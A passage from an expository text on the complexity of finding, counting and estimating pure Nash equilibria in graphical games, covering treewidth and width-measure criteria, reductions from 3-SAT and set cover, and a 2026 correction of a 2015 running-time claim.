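Networks without directed cycles are easy, but having few such cycles does not guarantee that a network is easy. Graph theorists have several measures of how far a directed graph is from having no directed cycles, including directed treewidth, D-width, DAG-width and Kelly-width. Jiang and Safari considered whether any of these might give a better criterion than treewidth, and their theorem shows that none does.

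The 3-SAT game shows why. Variable players influence clause players, who influence their P and Q, and the only directed cycles are those between P and Q. The directed measures therefore stay small however long the formula is, even though the problem is NP-complete. One pair of players at the end of a chain of arrows can restrict the choices of everyone before them. Deletion does not help either, because P and Q influence each other.

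### Why every other family is hard

The hard half of the theorem relies on a result about homomorphisms. A *homomorphism* from a graph G to a graph H maps the vertices of G to vertices of H so that every edge of G lands on an edge of H. A graph has a homomorphism to the triangle exactly when its vertices can be coloured with three colours so that adjacent vertices get different colours. A complete graph on k vertices has a homomorphism to H exactly when H contains k mutually adjacent vertices.

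Equilibria are also homomorphisms between two *coloured hypergraphs*. The first represents the network. Its vertices are the players, and each player's group is a hyperedge with its own colour, written as an ordered list that begins with that player. The second has the strategies as its vertices. Its hyperedges are the combinations of strategies in which a player is best-responding, in that player's colour. A profile maps players to strategies, and it is an equilibrium exactly when it sends every group to a hyperedge of the same colour.

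Grohe, in *The complexity of homomorphism and constraint satisfaction problems*, showed which restrictions on G make it easy to decide whether G has a homomorphism to an arbitrary H. For recursively enumerable families with hyperedges of bounded size, and assuming FPT ≠ W[1], the problem is easy exactly when the family has bounded treewidth *up to homomorphic equivalence*. Two hypergraphs are homomorphically equivalent if each has a homomorphism to the other. They then have homomorphisms to exactly the same targets, because we can compose the maps. For example, a network made of two groups with edges only between the groups is equivalent to a single edge. Grohe's proof uses the fact that a graph of large treewidth contains a large grid, possibly after we merge some adjacent vertices, and this grid can encode the problem of finding k mutually adjacent vertices.

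To apply this theorem to games, we have to turn homomorphism problems into games on the same network. The family of networks is given in advance, so we can choose only the payoffs. Gottlob and colleagues also choose the networks in their NP-completeness proof, so it shows only that some networks are hard.

Jiang and Safari start with any reduced graph G and any target H. Each player's strategies are the vertices of H and two *failure strategies*, T and B. The payoffs are as follows:

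- A player whose group's choices form a hyperedge of H in the player's colour gets 100.
- Otherwise, a player who chose a vertex of H gets −100, while T and B pay at least −1.
- Some failing players also play a version of matching pennies. From any player, the arcs lead eventually to a part of the network that they never leave. Since everyone in G influences someone, this part contains a directed cycle. On one such cycle in each of these parts, every player wants to copy the failure strategy of the player before them, except for one who wants the opposite.

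If a homomorphism exists, everyone can follow it and get 100, which is an equilibrium. If none exists, some player's group does not form a hyperedge, so that player prefers T or B. Everyone this player influences then also prefers T or B, and this spreads along the arcs until it reaches one of the chosen cycles. The players on that cycle cannot all be playing best responses, so the game has no equilibrium.

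Two players, X and Y, influence each other, and the target has vertices 1 and 2. If X's colour allows only the combination 11 and Y's allows only 22, then when both play 1, X gets 100 but Y has no allowed combination and prefers T or B. Once Y switches, X has no allowed combination either, and the two play matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. If Y's colour also allows 11, both playing 1 is an equilibrium.

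The construction shows why the proof needs players who influence others. If Y influenced nobody, Y could play T and the game would have a pure equilibrium. Unlike a variable in a constraint problem, which can run out of allowed values, a player always has a best response.

Each player has their own colour, so a homomorphism cannot merge players. Treewidth up to homomorphic equivalence, which Grohe's theorem uses, therefore equals ordinary treewidth here. With bounded in-degree, the treewidths of the network and its hypergraph differ by at most a constant factor. So if a family's reduced graphs have unbounded treewidth, the problem is hard on those graphs.

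To transfer the hardness to the original networks, the proof lists the members of the family until it finds one that reduces to a given reduced graph. This search may take extremely long, but its running time depends only on the reduced graph, which fixed-parameter tractability allows. The family must be recursively enumerable so that its members can be listed.

### When players share a payoff function

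A graphical game has a separate payoff table for each player, even if many tables are identical. In a *coloured hypergraphical game*, groups of the same colour have the same payoff function. Players can then be interchangeable, so homomorphic equivalence does matter. Jiang and Safari prove that a family of these games with groups of bounded size is easy exactly when its reduced hypergraphs have bounded treewidth up to homomorphic equivalence.

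Their example has four kinds of players, where i and j each run from 1 to m:

| Players | Number | Payoff depends on |
|---|---|---|
| lᵢ | m | only their own choice |
| rⱼ | m | only their own choice |
| xᵢⱼ | m² | their own choice, yᵢⱼ, lᵢ and rⱼ |
| yᵢⱼ | m² | their own choice, xᵢⱼ, lᵢ and rⱼ |

All players of the same kind share a payoff function. The paper gives the number of players as m² + 2m, but the players of the kinds it lists add up to 2m² + 2m. With m = 10, that is 220 players rather than 120.

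Every lᵢ belongs to a group with every rⱼ, so the treewidth is at least m. Deletion removes no players, because each l and r influences some x and y, and each xᵢⱼ and yᵢⱼ influence each other. If the players had separate payoff functions, this family would be hard. With shared functions, the players l₁, r₁, x₁₁ and y₁₁ are enough to decide whether an equilibrium exists. Their payoffs depend only on one another, so any equilibrium of the whole game contains an equilibrium of these four. Conversely, if the four are in equilibrium, every other player can copy whichever of them is of the same kind. Each player then has the same choices and payoffs as the player they copy, and so is best-responding. With 220 players and α strategies each, this leaves α⁴ profiles to check instead of α²²⁰.

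The hardness proof needs a new construction, because matching pennies requires one player on the cycle to behave differently. Jiang and Safari instead number the failure strategies. Each player wants a number one higher than the highest among the players who influence them, wrapping around from the last number to the first. Suppose n players can all reach one another along arcs and the numbers run from 0 to n. Repeatedly stepping back from a player to the influencer with the highest number eventually closes a cycle. In an equilibrium, the numbers would increase by one at each step along the arcs of this cycle. Returning to the starting number would take n + 1 steps, but the cycle has at most n, so no equilibrium exists. To handle players outside such a group, the full proof extends the list to 2n + 1 numbers.

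Chen, Gottlob and colleagues (2020) point out in *Semantic Width and the Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that finding the smallest equivalent hypergraph is intractable in general, but the algorithm does not need it. If the equivalent hypergraph has treewidth k, the algorithm only has to list the combinations of choices for every set of at most k + 1 players. It then repeatedly deletes those that fail a test, contain a deleted combination, or have at most k players and cannot be extended to some further player. The game has an equilibrium exactly when some combinations remain.

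### Any number of neighbours

Jiang and Safari leave out networks of unbounded in-degree because the payoff tables become too large for practical use. However, a table for twenty players with two strategies each is still manageable, and treewidth is the wrong measure for games on these networks. For example, finding an equilibrium on the complete network is easy because its hypertree width is 1.

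*Constraint Solving via Fractional Edge Covers* (Grohe and Marx, 2017) defines a more general measure, the *fractional hypertree width*. Hypertree width counts the tables needed to cover a bag. The fractional version allows tables to have fractional weights, as long as the weights of the tables containing each player add up to at least 1. For example, if B depends on A, C on B, and A on C, covering all three players takes two whole tables, but giving each of the three tables weight ½ also covers them, for a total of 3/2.

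This total limits the number of solutions. Suppose each relation has at most N rows and the game has S equilibria. An equilibrium chosen uniformly at random contains log S bits of information. Shearer's lemma implies that the information in the three pairs adds up to at least 2 log S, because each player is in two pairs. Each pair contains at most log N bits, so 2 log S ≤ 3 log N and S ≤ N^(3/2). With 100 rows per relation, there are at most 1,000 equilibria, while covering with two whole tables gives a bound of 10,000.

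Grohe and Marx show that constraint problems of bounded fractional hypertree width can be solved in polynomial time. The result also applies to games, which they do not discuss, because translating payoff tables into relations keeps the same hypergraph. The gain over bounded hypertree width may be small in practice. Chen and colleagues proved that a family of hypergraphs can have bounded fractional hypertree width and unbounded hypertree width only if, for every n, some hypergraph in the family contains a set of n vertices in which every non-empty subset is the set's overlap with some hyperedge. They consider this condition highly unnatural.

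### Choosing the decomposition to fit the game

The measures so far use the same decomposition for every game on a given hypergraph. *Tractable structures for constraint satisfaction with truth tables* (Marx, 2009) showed that it can be better to look at the numbers of strategies before choosing a decomposition. The paper studies constraints given as full truth tables, which have an entry for every combination, allowed or not. A payoff table also has an entry for every combination, so this setting is the closest match to a graphical game.

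Suppose four players, A, B, C and D, form a ring in which each depends only on the one before. If A and C have 1,000 strategies each and B and D have 10 each, every table has 10,000 entries. The decomposition with bags {A,B,C} and {A,C,D} has 10 million combinations per bag, while the one with bags {A,B,D} and {B,C,D} has only 100,000. If A and C had 10 strategies each and B and D had 1,000, the first decomposition would be better.

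In general, let M be the size of the largest table in such a ring. If neither A nor C has more than √M strategies, the bags {A,B,C} and {A,C,D} have at most M^(3/2) combinations each. Otherwise, suppose A has more than √M. B and D each share a table with A, so they have fewer than √M strategies, and the other decomposition, with bags {A,B,D} and {B,C,D}, meets the same bound. A decomposition chosen before the strategy counts are known can have a bag with close to M² combinations.

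*Adaptive width* measures this exponent. Each player gets a share between 0 and 1, and the shares in each hyperedge add up to at most 1. In a game, a player with Mˢ strategies has share s, so a bag whose shares add up to w has Mʷ strategy combinations. The adaptive width is at most w if, for every such assignment of shares, there is a tree decomposition in which the shares in each bag add up to at most w. The ring of four has adaptive width 3/2 and fractional hypertree width 2. Marx also constructed a family of hypergraphs in which adaptive width is bounded but fractional hypertree width is not.

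To find a suitable decomposition, Marx's algorithm replaces each variable with one vertex for each bit of its value, then runs a standard treewidth algorithm on the resulting graph. A player with 1,000 strategies becomes ten vertices, and one with ten strategies becomes four. If the adaptive width is at most c, the new graph's treewidth is at most proportional to c·log M, so even an algorithm that is exponential in the treewidth takes polynomial time. Marx does not discuss games, but his result implies that games of bounded adaptive width are easy however many neighbours each player has. The guarantee is weak in practice because it allows bags with up to M^(8c) combinations, which is M¹² for the ring of four.

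Listing only the allowed rows of each constraint makes the input shorter, so a running time polynomial in the input's length is harder to achieve. Marx defined *submodular width* for this case. Instead of adding up the players' shares, it allows any measure of sets of players that is at most 1 on each hyperedge, never falls when a player joins a set, and rises by no more when the same player joins a larger set containing the first. The algorithm splits the relations into parts in which partial solutions all have roughly the same number of extensions, and chooses a separate decomposition for each part. When submodular width is bounded, this makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable, but the running time is doubly exponential in the number of players.

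The usual measures form a chain:

adaptive ≤ submodular ≤ fractional hypertree ≤ hypertree ≤ treewidth of the primal graph + 1.

Marx proved that submodular width is at most proportional to the fourth power of adaptive width, so if one is bounded, so is the other. Since the payoff tables are also written out in full, we can again infer that finding an equilibrium takes polynomial time in games of bounded submodular width.

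### What remains open without a bound on neighbours

It is less clear whether bounded adaptive width is necessary. Marx proved that constraint problems are not fixed-parameter tractable on any recursively enumerable family of unbounded submodular width, even with full truth tables, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails. Anthropic's subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so the proof is no longer evidence that these families are hard. Chen and colleagues extended the characterisation to submodular width up to homomorphic equivalence, but their hardness result depends on the same hypothesis. The 2009 paper relied on a different conjecture, that no algorithm for constraints on pairs of variables substantially improves on the treewidth method, but the evidence it cited also assumed the hypothesis. Grohe's theorem assumes only FPT ≠ W[1], and so does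 Jiang and Safari's, which depends on it.

Jiang and Safari list unbounded in-degree as a direction for future work. A simple argument that is not in their paper shows that their criterion would have to change. If we add to each game in a hard family one player who depends on everybody and influences nobody, the reduction deletes this player, so the reduced graphs stay the same and their treewidth is still unbounded. But the new player's table has an entry for every profile of the others, so trying all the profiles takes time polynomial in the input size.

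Grids whose arcs point right and down have unbounded adaptive width, yet every game on them has an equilibrium. So the adaptive width of the whole dependency hypergraph, with no players deleted, is not the right criterion either. A full characterisation would have to account for both the players who can be deleted and the size of their tables.

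## When is counting harder than finding?

The criteria above for easy networks concern whether an equilibrium exists. Counting equilibria is at least as hard, because a count also shows whether there are any, and it is often much harder. Counting pure equilibria belongs to *#P*, the class of problems that count solutions checkable in polynomial time. A #P-hard problem in this class is called *#P-complete*. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) remark in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that the most interesting #P-hardness results are those where finding a solution is easy. Pure equilibria provide several examples.

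### Best-shot games on undirected networks

In the best-shot game on an undirected network, one pass through the players finds an equilibrium. The players can also reach one on their own by taking turns switching to a best response, with one turn each per round. *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* (2021) proves that play then settles within two rounds from any starting profile. After the first round, no two neighbours both provide, because each provider had no providing neighbour when they took their turn, and their neighbours had no reason to start afterwards. In the second round, players who are not providing and have no providing neighbour at their turn start to provide, and nobody stops.

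Counting these equilibria means counting maximal independent sets. Vadhan (2001), in *The Complexity of Counting in Sparse, Regular, and Planar Graphs*, proved that counting independent sets, and extremal variants such as the maximal ones, is #P-complete even on planar bipartite graphs of bounded degree. A planar graph can be drawn without crossing edges, and a bipartite graph's vertices can be split into two sets with edges only between them. The problem is also #P-complete on graphs where every vertex has the same constant number of neighbours. Bounded degree keeps the payoff tables short, so the hardness applies to graphical games written out as tables.

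A proof for another class of networks, chordal graphs, shows where the difficulty comes from. A graph is *chordal* if every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge between two vertices that are not consecutive on the cycle. Okamoto, Uno and Uehara (2008), in *Counting the Number of Independent Sets in Chordal Graphs*, count all the independent sets of a chordal graph in linear time, but prove that counting the maximal ones is #P-complete. Their proof starts from the #P-complete problem of counting *set covers*, which are selections from a given list of sets that together contain every element.

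They turn the list into a network with one town for each element, one for each set, and a partner for each set. The element towns are all neighbours of one another, each set town is a neighbour of the elements it contains, and each partner's only neighbour is its set town. The equilibria fall into two groups:

- If no element town provides, exactly one town in each pair of set and partner does. Every element town needs a providing neighbour, so the providing set towns form a set cover. Each cover gives one equilibrium.
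- If the town for element x provides, no other element town does, and neither do the sets that contain x. Every other set can either provide or leave it to its partner, which gives 2ᵏ equilibria if k sets do not contain x.

For the elements 1 to 4 and the sets {1,2}, {1,3,4} and {2,3}, the network has ten towns. Elements 1, 2 and 3 are each missing from one set, so each of their towns provides in 2 equilibria. Element 4 is missing from two sets, so its town provides in 4. An element town therefore provides in 2 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 10 equilibria. The game has 13 equilibria in total, so there are 13 − 10 = 3 set covers. The number to subtract is easy to compute for any list of sets, so a fast method for counting equilibria would also count set covers quickly.

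The groups of mutual neighbours in a chordal graph can be arranged in a tree, much like a join tree. Counting independent sets is easy because one can check independence within each group. But a town's neighbours can be spread over many groups, so checking that it has a providing neighbour involves all of those groups.

Element towns in this construction can have many neighbours, which would make their payoff tables exponentially long. The theorem therefore applies to best-shot games described only by their network, not to games written as payoff tables.

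Counting is still easy on some classes of networks. Okamoto and colleagues point out that it is easy if we remove the partners from their network, because then either exactly one element town provides, which determines what every set town does, or all the set towns provide. Counting is also easy on *convex* bipartite graphs, where the vertices on one side can be put in a line so that each vertex on the other side has consecutive neighbours. Lin (2018) notes in *Counting independent sets and maximal independent sets in some subclasses of bipartite graphs* that the problem is #P-complete if the vertices are instead arranged in a tree, with the neighbours of each vertex on the other side forming a connected part of it.

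### Networks without directed cycles

As explained above, a game on a network without directed cycles always has an equilibrium. If no player has two strategies tied for best, there is exactly one, because each player's choice is forced once the players they depend on have chosen. With ties, counting the equilibria is #P-hard, even if no player depends on more than three others. This hardness result is deduced below from the hardness of counting satisfying assignments and is not a published theorem.

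A 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses can be turned into a graphical game. Each variable becomes a player with strategies 0 and 1 and a constant payoff. Each clause becomes n + 1 identical players, who also choose 0 or 1. A clause player always gets 1 for playing 0. For playing 1, the player gets 1 if the variable players' choices make the clause true and 0 if they make it false. A clause player therefore has two best responses if the clause is true and one if it is false.

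Suppose an assignment makes exactly k clauses true. The players for those clauses can choose freely, so the assignment appears in 2^(k(n+1)) equilibria. Let cₖ be the number of assignments that make exactly k clauses true, and let B = 2^(n+1). The number of equilibria is then

c₀ + c₁B + c₂B² + … + cₘBᵐ.

There are only 2ⁿ assignments, so every cₖ is smaller than B, and the numbers cₖ are the digits of the total in base B. The digit in front of Bᵐ is the number of assignments that satisfy the whole formula.

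For the single clause "x or y or not z", n is 3 and B is 16. Seven assignments make the clause true, and for each of them the clause's four players have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of best responses. The eighth assignment makes the clause false and leaves one combination. The game therefore has 7·16 + 1 = 113 equilibria, and the leading digit in base 16 is 7, the number of satisfying assignments. For the unsatisfiable formula with the clauses "x" and "not x", n is 1 and B is 4. Each of the two assignments makes exactly one clause true, so there are 2·4 = 8 equilibria. The digits in base 4 are 0, 2 and 0, and the leading 0 means that no assignment satisfies the formula.

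The game is small enough for the reduction to run in polynomial time. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives 100 + 400 × 101 = 40,500 players, and no payoff table has more than 16 entries. Finding an equilibrium takes one pass through the players, but a fast algorithm for counting them could also be used to count the satisfying assignments of any formula.

### Players with the same payoff function

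Jiang and Safari showed that when players share payoff functions, it can be easy to decide whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists, even on networks of large treewidth, because some players can copy others. This does not help with counting, since the total must also include equilibria in which the players do not copy each other.

In one example, the payoffs of players lᵢ and rⱼ depend only on their own actions, while the payoffs of each pair xᵢⱼ and yᵢⱼ depend on lᵢ, rⱼ and each other. We can choose payoffs that make the pure equilibria of this game hard to count. Take a bipartite graph H, and let each lᵢ be indifferent between the vertices on the left side of H and each rⱼ between those on the right. If the vertices chosen by lᵢ and rⱼ are joined in H, the game between xᵢⱼ and yᵢⱼ has one pure equilibrium. Otherwise, they play matching pennies.

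The game has an equilibrium exactly when H has an edge, because all the l players can choose one end of it and all the r players the other. An equilibrium is a choice of m left vertices and m right vertices, one for each player and with repeats allowed, such that every chosen left vertex is joined to every chosen right vertex. Suppose H has left vertices a and b, right vertices c and d, and edges a-c, b-c and b-d. With m = 1 there are three equilibria, one per edge. With m = 2 there are seven. If both l players choose b, each r player can choose c or d, which gives four equilibria. In the other three equilibria, at least one l player chooses a, so both r players must choose c.

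These equilibria are the homomorphisms to H that send left vertices to left vertices, from the graph that joins each of m left vertices to each of m right vertices. That graph is homomorphically equivalent to a single edge, but its treewidth is m. Dalmau and Jonsson proved in 2004 that, for recursively enumerable families with hyperedges of bounded size, counting homomorphisms is easy exactly when the treewidth itself is bounded. Durand and Mengel cite the corresponding criterion for constraint problems. Dalmau and Jonsson's theorem assumes that *#W[1]-hard* problems, which are at least as hard as counting the sets of k mutually adjacent vertices in a network, are not fixed-parameter tractable. This assumption is at least as safe as the one behind Jiang and Safari's theorem, because counting these sets also shows whether one exists.

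The criterion extends to games by a further deduction. Given any network of n players with bounded in-degree, and any constraint problem with one relation for each player's group, we can build a game in which each strategy consists of a value and a label from 1 to T. A player gets 1 if the group's values satisfy the relation or the player's own label is 1, and 0 otherwise. Every profile in which all labels are 1 is an equilibrium, so finding one is trivial.

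If a choice of values satisfies exactly k relations, those k players can use any label and the others must use label 1, so there are Tᵏ equilibria with these values. The total is

c₀ + c₁T + … + cₙTⁿ,

where cₖ is now the number of value choices that satisfy exactly k relations. A polynomial of degree n is determined by its values at n + 1 points. Counting the equilibria for T = 1, 2, …, n + 1 therefore gives all the coefficients, including cₙ, the number of solutions to the constraint problem. The tables stay polynomial in size because the in-degree is bounded. If players share a payoff function, their relations are the same too, and the argument still works.

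For recursively enumerable families of networks with bounded in-degree, counting is therefore easy exactly when the treewidth of the networks themselves is bounded. Neither deleting players without influence nor sharing payoff functions changes this. For example, finding an equilibrium is easy on square grids whose arcs all point right or down, but counting the equilibria is hard for the family as a whole.

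### Counting the behaviour of some players

Leaving a single player out of the count can make counting #P-hard, even on a tree. Durand and Mengel credit this result to Pichler and Skritek. A game on a star with no players who play matching pennies shows why.

The construction again starts from a 3-SAT formula with n variables. The centre, Y, chooses one of the clauses and always gets the same payoff. Each variable has a spoke, a player who chooses 0 or 1 and whose only neighbour is Y. If Y's clause contains the variable, the spoke's only best response is the value that makes the variable's literal in that clause false. Otherwise, the spoke is indifferent.

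Counting the equilibria is easy because each choice by Y leaves a fixed number of spokes indifferent. But if we ignore Y's choice, the spokes' equilibrium choices are the assignments that make at least one clause false. The number of distinct combinations of spoke choices is therefore 2ⁿ minus the number of satisfying assignments, so computing it is #P-hard.

Suppose the formula is (x or y) and (y or z). If Y chooses the first clause, x and y must be 0 and z is free. If Y chooses the second, y and z must be 0 and x is free. This gives four equilibria, but x = y = z = 0 appears in two of them, so they contain three distinct assignments to x, y and z. These three make the formula false, so the other 8 − 3 = 5 assignments satisfy it.

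Durand and Mengel identify what makes such counts hard with a measure called *quantified star size*. Roughly, it is the largest number of chosen players who each share a group with someone in the same connected set of left-out players, but no two of whom share a group with each other. In the star above, leaving out Y gives a star size of n. In the game of the five friends, leaving out George gives 1, because he shares a group only with Frank and Pauline, who also share it with each other.

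Durand and Mengel prove that, for recursively enumerable families of hypergraphs with bounded hypertree width, counting the distinct combinations takes polynomial time exactly when the star size is bounded. They assume that #W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.

### Estimating the number of equilibria

An estimate may be good enough when an exact count is out of reach. The usual standard is a *fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme* (FPRAS). For any error ε between 0 and 1, this randomised algorithm returns a number between e^(−ε) and e^ε times the true count with probability at least 3/4. It must run in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε.

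An FPRAS for graphical games in general would also decide whether an equilibrium exists, because its allowed estimates are all 0 if there are no equilibria and all positive if there is at least one. Deciding existence is NP-complete, so every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised algorithm. Complexity theorists write this as NP = RP and consider it about as unlikely as P = NP.

The same obstacle affects best-shot games in which influence runs one way. For example, a ring of three towns, each protected only by the town before it, has no equilibrium. In *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2021) turn any 3-SAT formula into a directed best-shot game whose equilibria correspond one to one with the formula's satisfying assignments. Counting the equilibria of these games is therefore #P-hard and has no FPRAS unless NP = RP.

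Counting equilibria can be hard even when one is guaranteed to exist. Conitzer and Sandholm convert a formula into a two-player game that has one Nash equilibrium for each satisfying assignment, plus one that exists for every formula. The game therefore has one equilibrium if the formula cannot be satisfied and at least two if it can, so an estimate always within 20% of the true number would be enough to decide whether the formula can be satisfied. Most of these equilibria are mixed, so their result is not about counting pure equilibria, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

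On networks without directed cycles, the gap becomes much wider if each clause has t = n + 200 clause players instead of n + 1. If the formula can be satisfied, the game has at least 2^(tm) equilibria. If it can't, each of the 2ⁿ assignments makes at most m − 1 clauses true, so the game has at most 2^(tm − 200) equilibria. An algorithm that estimates the number of equilibria to within a factor of less than 2¹⁰⁰ would therefore solve 3-SAT. This too is a deduction, and it applies to games with small payoff tables in which finding an equilibrium is trivial.

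For best-shot games on undirected networks, Goldberg, Gysel and Lapinskas (2014), in *Approximately Counting Locally-Optimal Structures*, proved that estimating the number of equilibria is as hard as estimating the number of satisfying assignments of a formula, even if the network is bipartite. They start from any graph with n vertices and m edges whose independent sets we want to count, and build a best-shot network from it:

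1. Attach a new town to each original vertex. It provides exactly when the original vertex does not, so every original vertex is protected whatever the others do.
2. Replace each edge with t = n + 2 separate paths, each with three new towns between the two ends.

If both ends of an edge provide, the towns on each path can be in equilibrium in only one way, with the middle town providing. If at most one end provides, there are two ways. Every independent set of the original graph therefore appears in 2^(tm) equilibria, and any other set of vertices appears in at most 2^(t(m−1)). Dividing the number of equilibria by 2^(tm) gives the number of independent sets plus an error of at most 1/4. For a single-edge graph, t is 4 and the network has 16 towns. It has 3·16 + 1 = 49 equilibria, and 49/16 ≈ 3.06, which is close to 3, the number of independent sets.

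Zhang and Su (2024), in *Approximately counting maximal independent set is equivalent to #SAT*, say they are the first to prove this equivalence for general graphs, but Goldberg and colleagues' 2014 theorem for bipartite graphs already implies it, since bipartite graphs are a special case. The 2014 proof does not cover best-shot games written as payoff tables, because it builds a network in which each original vertex has more than n neighbours for each of its original edges, so the tables would be exponentially long.

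Goldberg and colleagues also found that the usual order of difficulty can reverse. On a bipartite network, finding an equilibrium with the most providers takes more work than finding an arbitrary one. But estimating the number of equilibria with the most providers is only as hard as estimating the number of independent sets in a bipartite graph, which researchers believe is easier than estimating the number of satisfying assignments. If they are right, estimating the number of all equilibria is harder than estimating the number of those with the most providers.

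Estimation helps when we count the distinct behaviours of only some players. In the star game, we draw an equilibrium at random, count how many of Y's strategies fit the spokes' choices, and record 1 divided by that number. The average record over all equilibria, multiplied by the number of equilibria, is the number of distinct behaviours of the spokes. With the clauses "x or y" and "y or z", the four equilibria give 1, 1, ½ and ½, so the average is ¾ and the count is ¾ × 4 = 3. If Y has m strategies, every record is at least 1/m, so the number of samples needed to estimate the average within a given relative error grows only polynomially with m.

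When many players are left out, the records can be exponentially small and this method fails. *Approximately Counting Answers to Conjunctive Queries with Disequalities and Negations* (2021) gives an FPRAS for every family of bounded fractional hypertree width, wherever the chosen players are in the network. It also proves that if we can require certain players to choose different strategies, no FPRAS exists unless NP = RP, even on networks of treewidth 1. For example, suppose the players in a chain each choose a vertex of a graph, and the best responses of every player after the first are the neighbours of the previous player's vertex. The equilibria are the walks through the graph. If there are as many players as vertices and all their choices must differ, only the walks that visit every vertex exactly once remain, and deciding whether any exist is NP-complete.

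## How fast does the cost grow with the network's width and degree?

Finding and counting equilibria both take polynomial time on networks of bounded treewidth and in-degree. The exponent determines whether that is fast enough to be useful, and it grows with the treewidth and with Δ, the largest number of other players who affect any one player's payoff. A 2026 paper gave the best exponents now known and corrected a false claim in a 2015 paper that Δ hardly matters.

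### The standard bound

Since a player's test involves all the player's neighbours, the standard method adds them to every bag that contains the player. If the treewidth is tw, the largest bag then has about (Δ + 1)·tw players, and the running time is about

α^((Δ+1)·tw)

times a polynomial in the size of the payoff tables. Lampis and Lu credit this bound to Gottlob and colleagues and to Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, who reached it by different routes. With two strategies, three neighbours per player and treewidth 10, it comes to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

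### The 2015 claim

Thomas and van Leeuwen claimed in 2015 that α^tw times a polynomial is enough, but Lampis and Lu refuted this in July 2026, in a paper for that year's European Symposium on Algorithms. The claimed bound would have reduced 2⁴⁰ to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in the same example. The algorithm comes from Thomas's 2011 master's thesis, *Games on Graphs*. Lampis and Lu say researchers had accepted the result as the state of the art, and cite Papadimitriou and Peng's work on directed public goods games as an example.

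The claim is easy to believe because it holds on trees, where one pass through each payoff table is enough however many neighbours the players have. Thomas proved this and then tried to extend it to tree decompositions with larger bags, where two players in the same bag can share neighbours outside it.

Lampis and Lu give a game of four players in which this goes wrong. Players 2 and 3 are neighbours of each other and of both 1 and 4. Everyone has two strategies, and the payoffs of 1 and 4 never change. If 1 and 4 play the same strategy, 2 wants to match 3 and 3 wants to differ from 2. If 1 and 4 play different strategies, the roles of 2 and 3 are swapped:

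| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | Who would switch |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | 3 |
| same | different | 2 |
| different | same | 2 |
| different | different | 3 |

Players 2 and 3 are always playing matching pennies, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

The network has a tree decomposition with the bags {1,2,3} and {2,3,4}, joined through {2,3}. In Thomas's version of the algorithm, a player with a neighbour outside the bag passes the test if their strategy is a best response to at least one choice by that neighbour. All eight combinations in {1,2,3} pass, because player 2's strategy is a best response to one choice by player 4 and player 3's is a best response to the other. All eight combinations in {2,3,4} pass for the same reason, with player 1 now outside the bag. The algorithm wrongly concludes that all four players can play best responses at once, because it lets players 2 and 3 assume different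 choices by the same absent neighbour.

Thomas and van Leeuwen tried to prevent this by updating the neighbours' payoff tables whenever a player leaves the bags. Lampis and Lu point out that this would require a separate version of a player's table for each combination of choices by the neighbours who have left, and that the claimed running time does not account for these extra tables. In the example, a correct algorithm needs a bag with all four players.

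### Why no repair is likely

Lampis and Lu prove that finding a pure equilibrium is W[1]-hard with treewidth as the parameter, even if every player has only two strategies. An algorithm that runs in 2^tw times a polynomial would therefore make every problem in W[1] fixed-parameter tractable, so that running time is probably out of reach even with a different proof.

Their proof starts from the *multicoloured clique* problem. Its input is a graph whose vertices form k groups of n, and the task is to pick one vertex from each group so that all k are joined to one another. They turn it into a game with two kinds of players:

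- For each group, about log₂ n *encoders*, who each play 0 or 1 and always get the same payoff. Their joint choice spells out the number of a vertex in the group.
- For each pair of groups, a *checker*, who does best by playing 1 if the two encoded vertices are joined and 0 if not. A conditional matching-pennies pair rules out every equilibrium in which the checker plays 0.

The game has an equilibrium exactly when the graph has the required clique. Fewer than 3k² players are checkers or members of pennies pairs, and they form a *vertex cover*, meaning that every edge of the network touches at least one of them. The treewidth is at most the size of a vertex cover, because we can put the cover into every bag along with one other vertex. So the treewidth is less than 3k², however large n is.

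For five groups of 1,024 vertices, the game has 50 encoders, 10 checkers and 20 pennies players, and its treewidth is at most 30. With a million vertices in each group, the game would need 50 more encoders, but the treewidth would still be at most 30. The extra difficulty comes entirely from the number of neighbours. A checker in the first game has 22 neighbours and a payoff table with 2²³ entries, about 8 million, while a checker in the second has a table with 2⁴³ entries. The size of each table is still polynomial in n, but an algorithm has to combine several tables, and the 2015 bound left out this computation.

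The argument assumes that FPT ≠ W[1], which researchers still use as a working hypothesis after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for instance in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026). That paper notes that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to speed up the clique problem in general, even for k groups of only k vertices each. The four-player game shows directly that the 2015 algorithm gives a wrong answer, so it needs no assumption.

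### Which of the 2015 claims survive

Several other results in the 2015 paper and the thesis depended on the same algorithm, while others had separate proofs.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An equilibrium can be found in time α^tw times a polynomial | False if FPT ≠ W[1] |
| With two strategies per player, the problem is in P on every network | False if P ≠ NP, by Schoenebeck and Vadhan's theorem |
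| With few strategies, treewidth of order log n is easy for any number of neighbours | False if FPT ≠ W[1], as explained below |
| An equilibrium with the highest payoffs takes no longer to find | Loses its proof, which used the same tables |
| The problem is W[1]-hard by treewidth if strategies are unlimited | Stands, but the result for two strategies is stronger |
| No procedure shrinks every game to a size polynomial in its treewidth | Stands, under a conjecture about compression |
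| No algorithm takes time (α − ε)^tw times a polynomial | Rests on a hypothesis that is now false |

The result about shrinking games comes from combining many separate games into one. The combined game has an equilibrium exactly when each separate game does, and its treewidth is the largest of theirs. A procedure that always shrank games to a size polynomial in the treewidth would therefore compress any number of hard games into a single small game.

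The last row of the table assumes the *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH), which states that for every ε > 0 there is a clause length for which satisfiability with n variables cannot be solved in time (2 − ε)ⁿ. SETH implies the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the algorithms of October 2026 that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis also refuted SETH. The row's conclusion still follows from a weaker hypothesis, described below, which those algorithms do not refute.

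### Storing the smaller part

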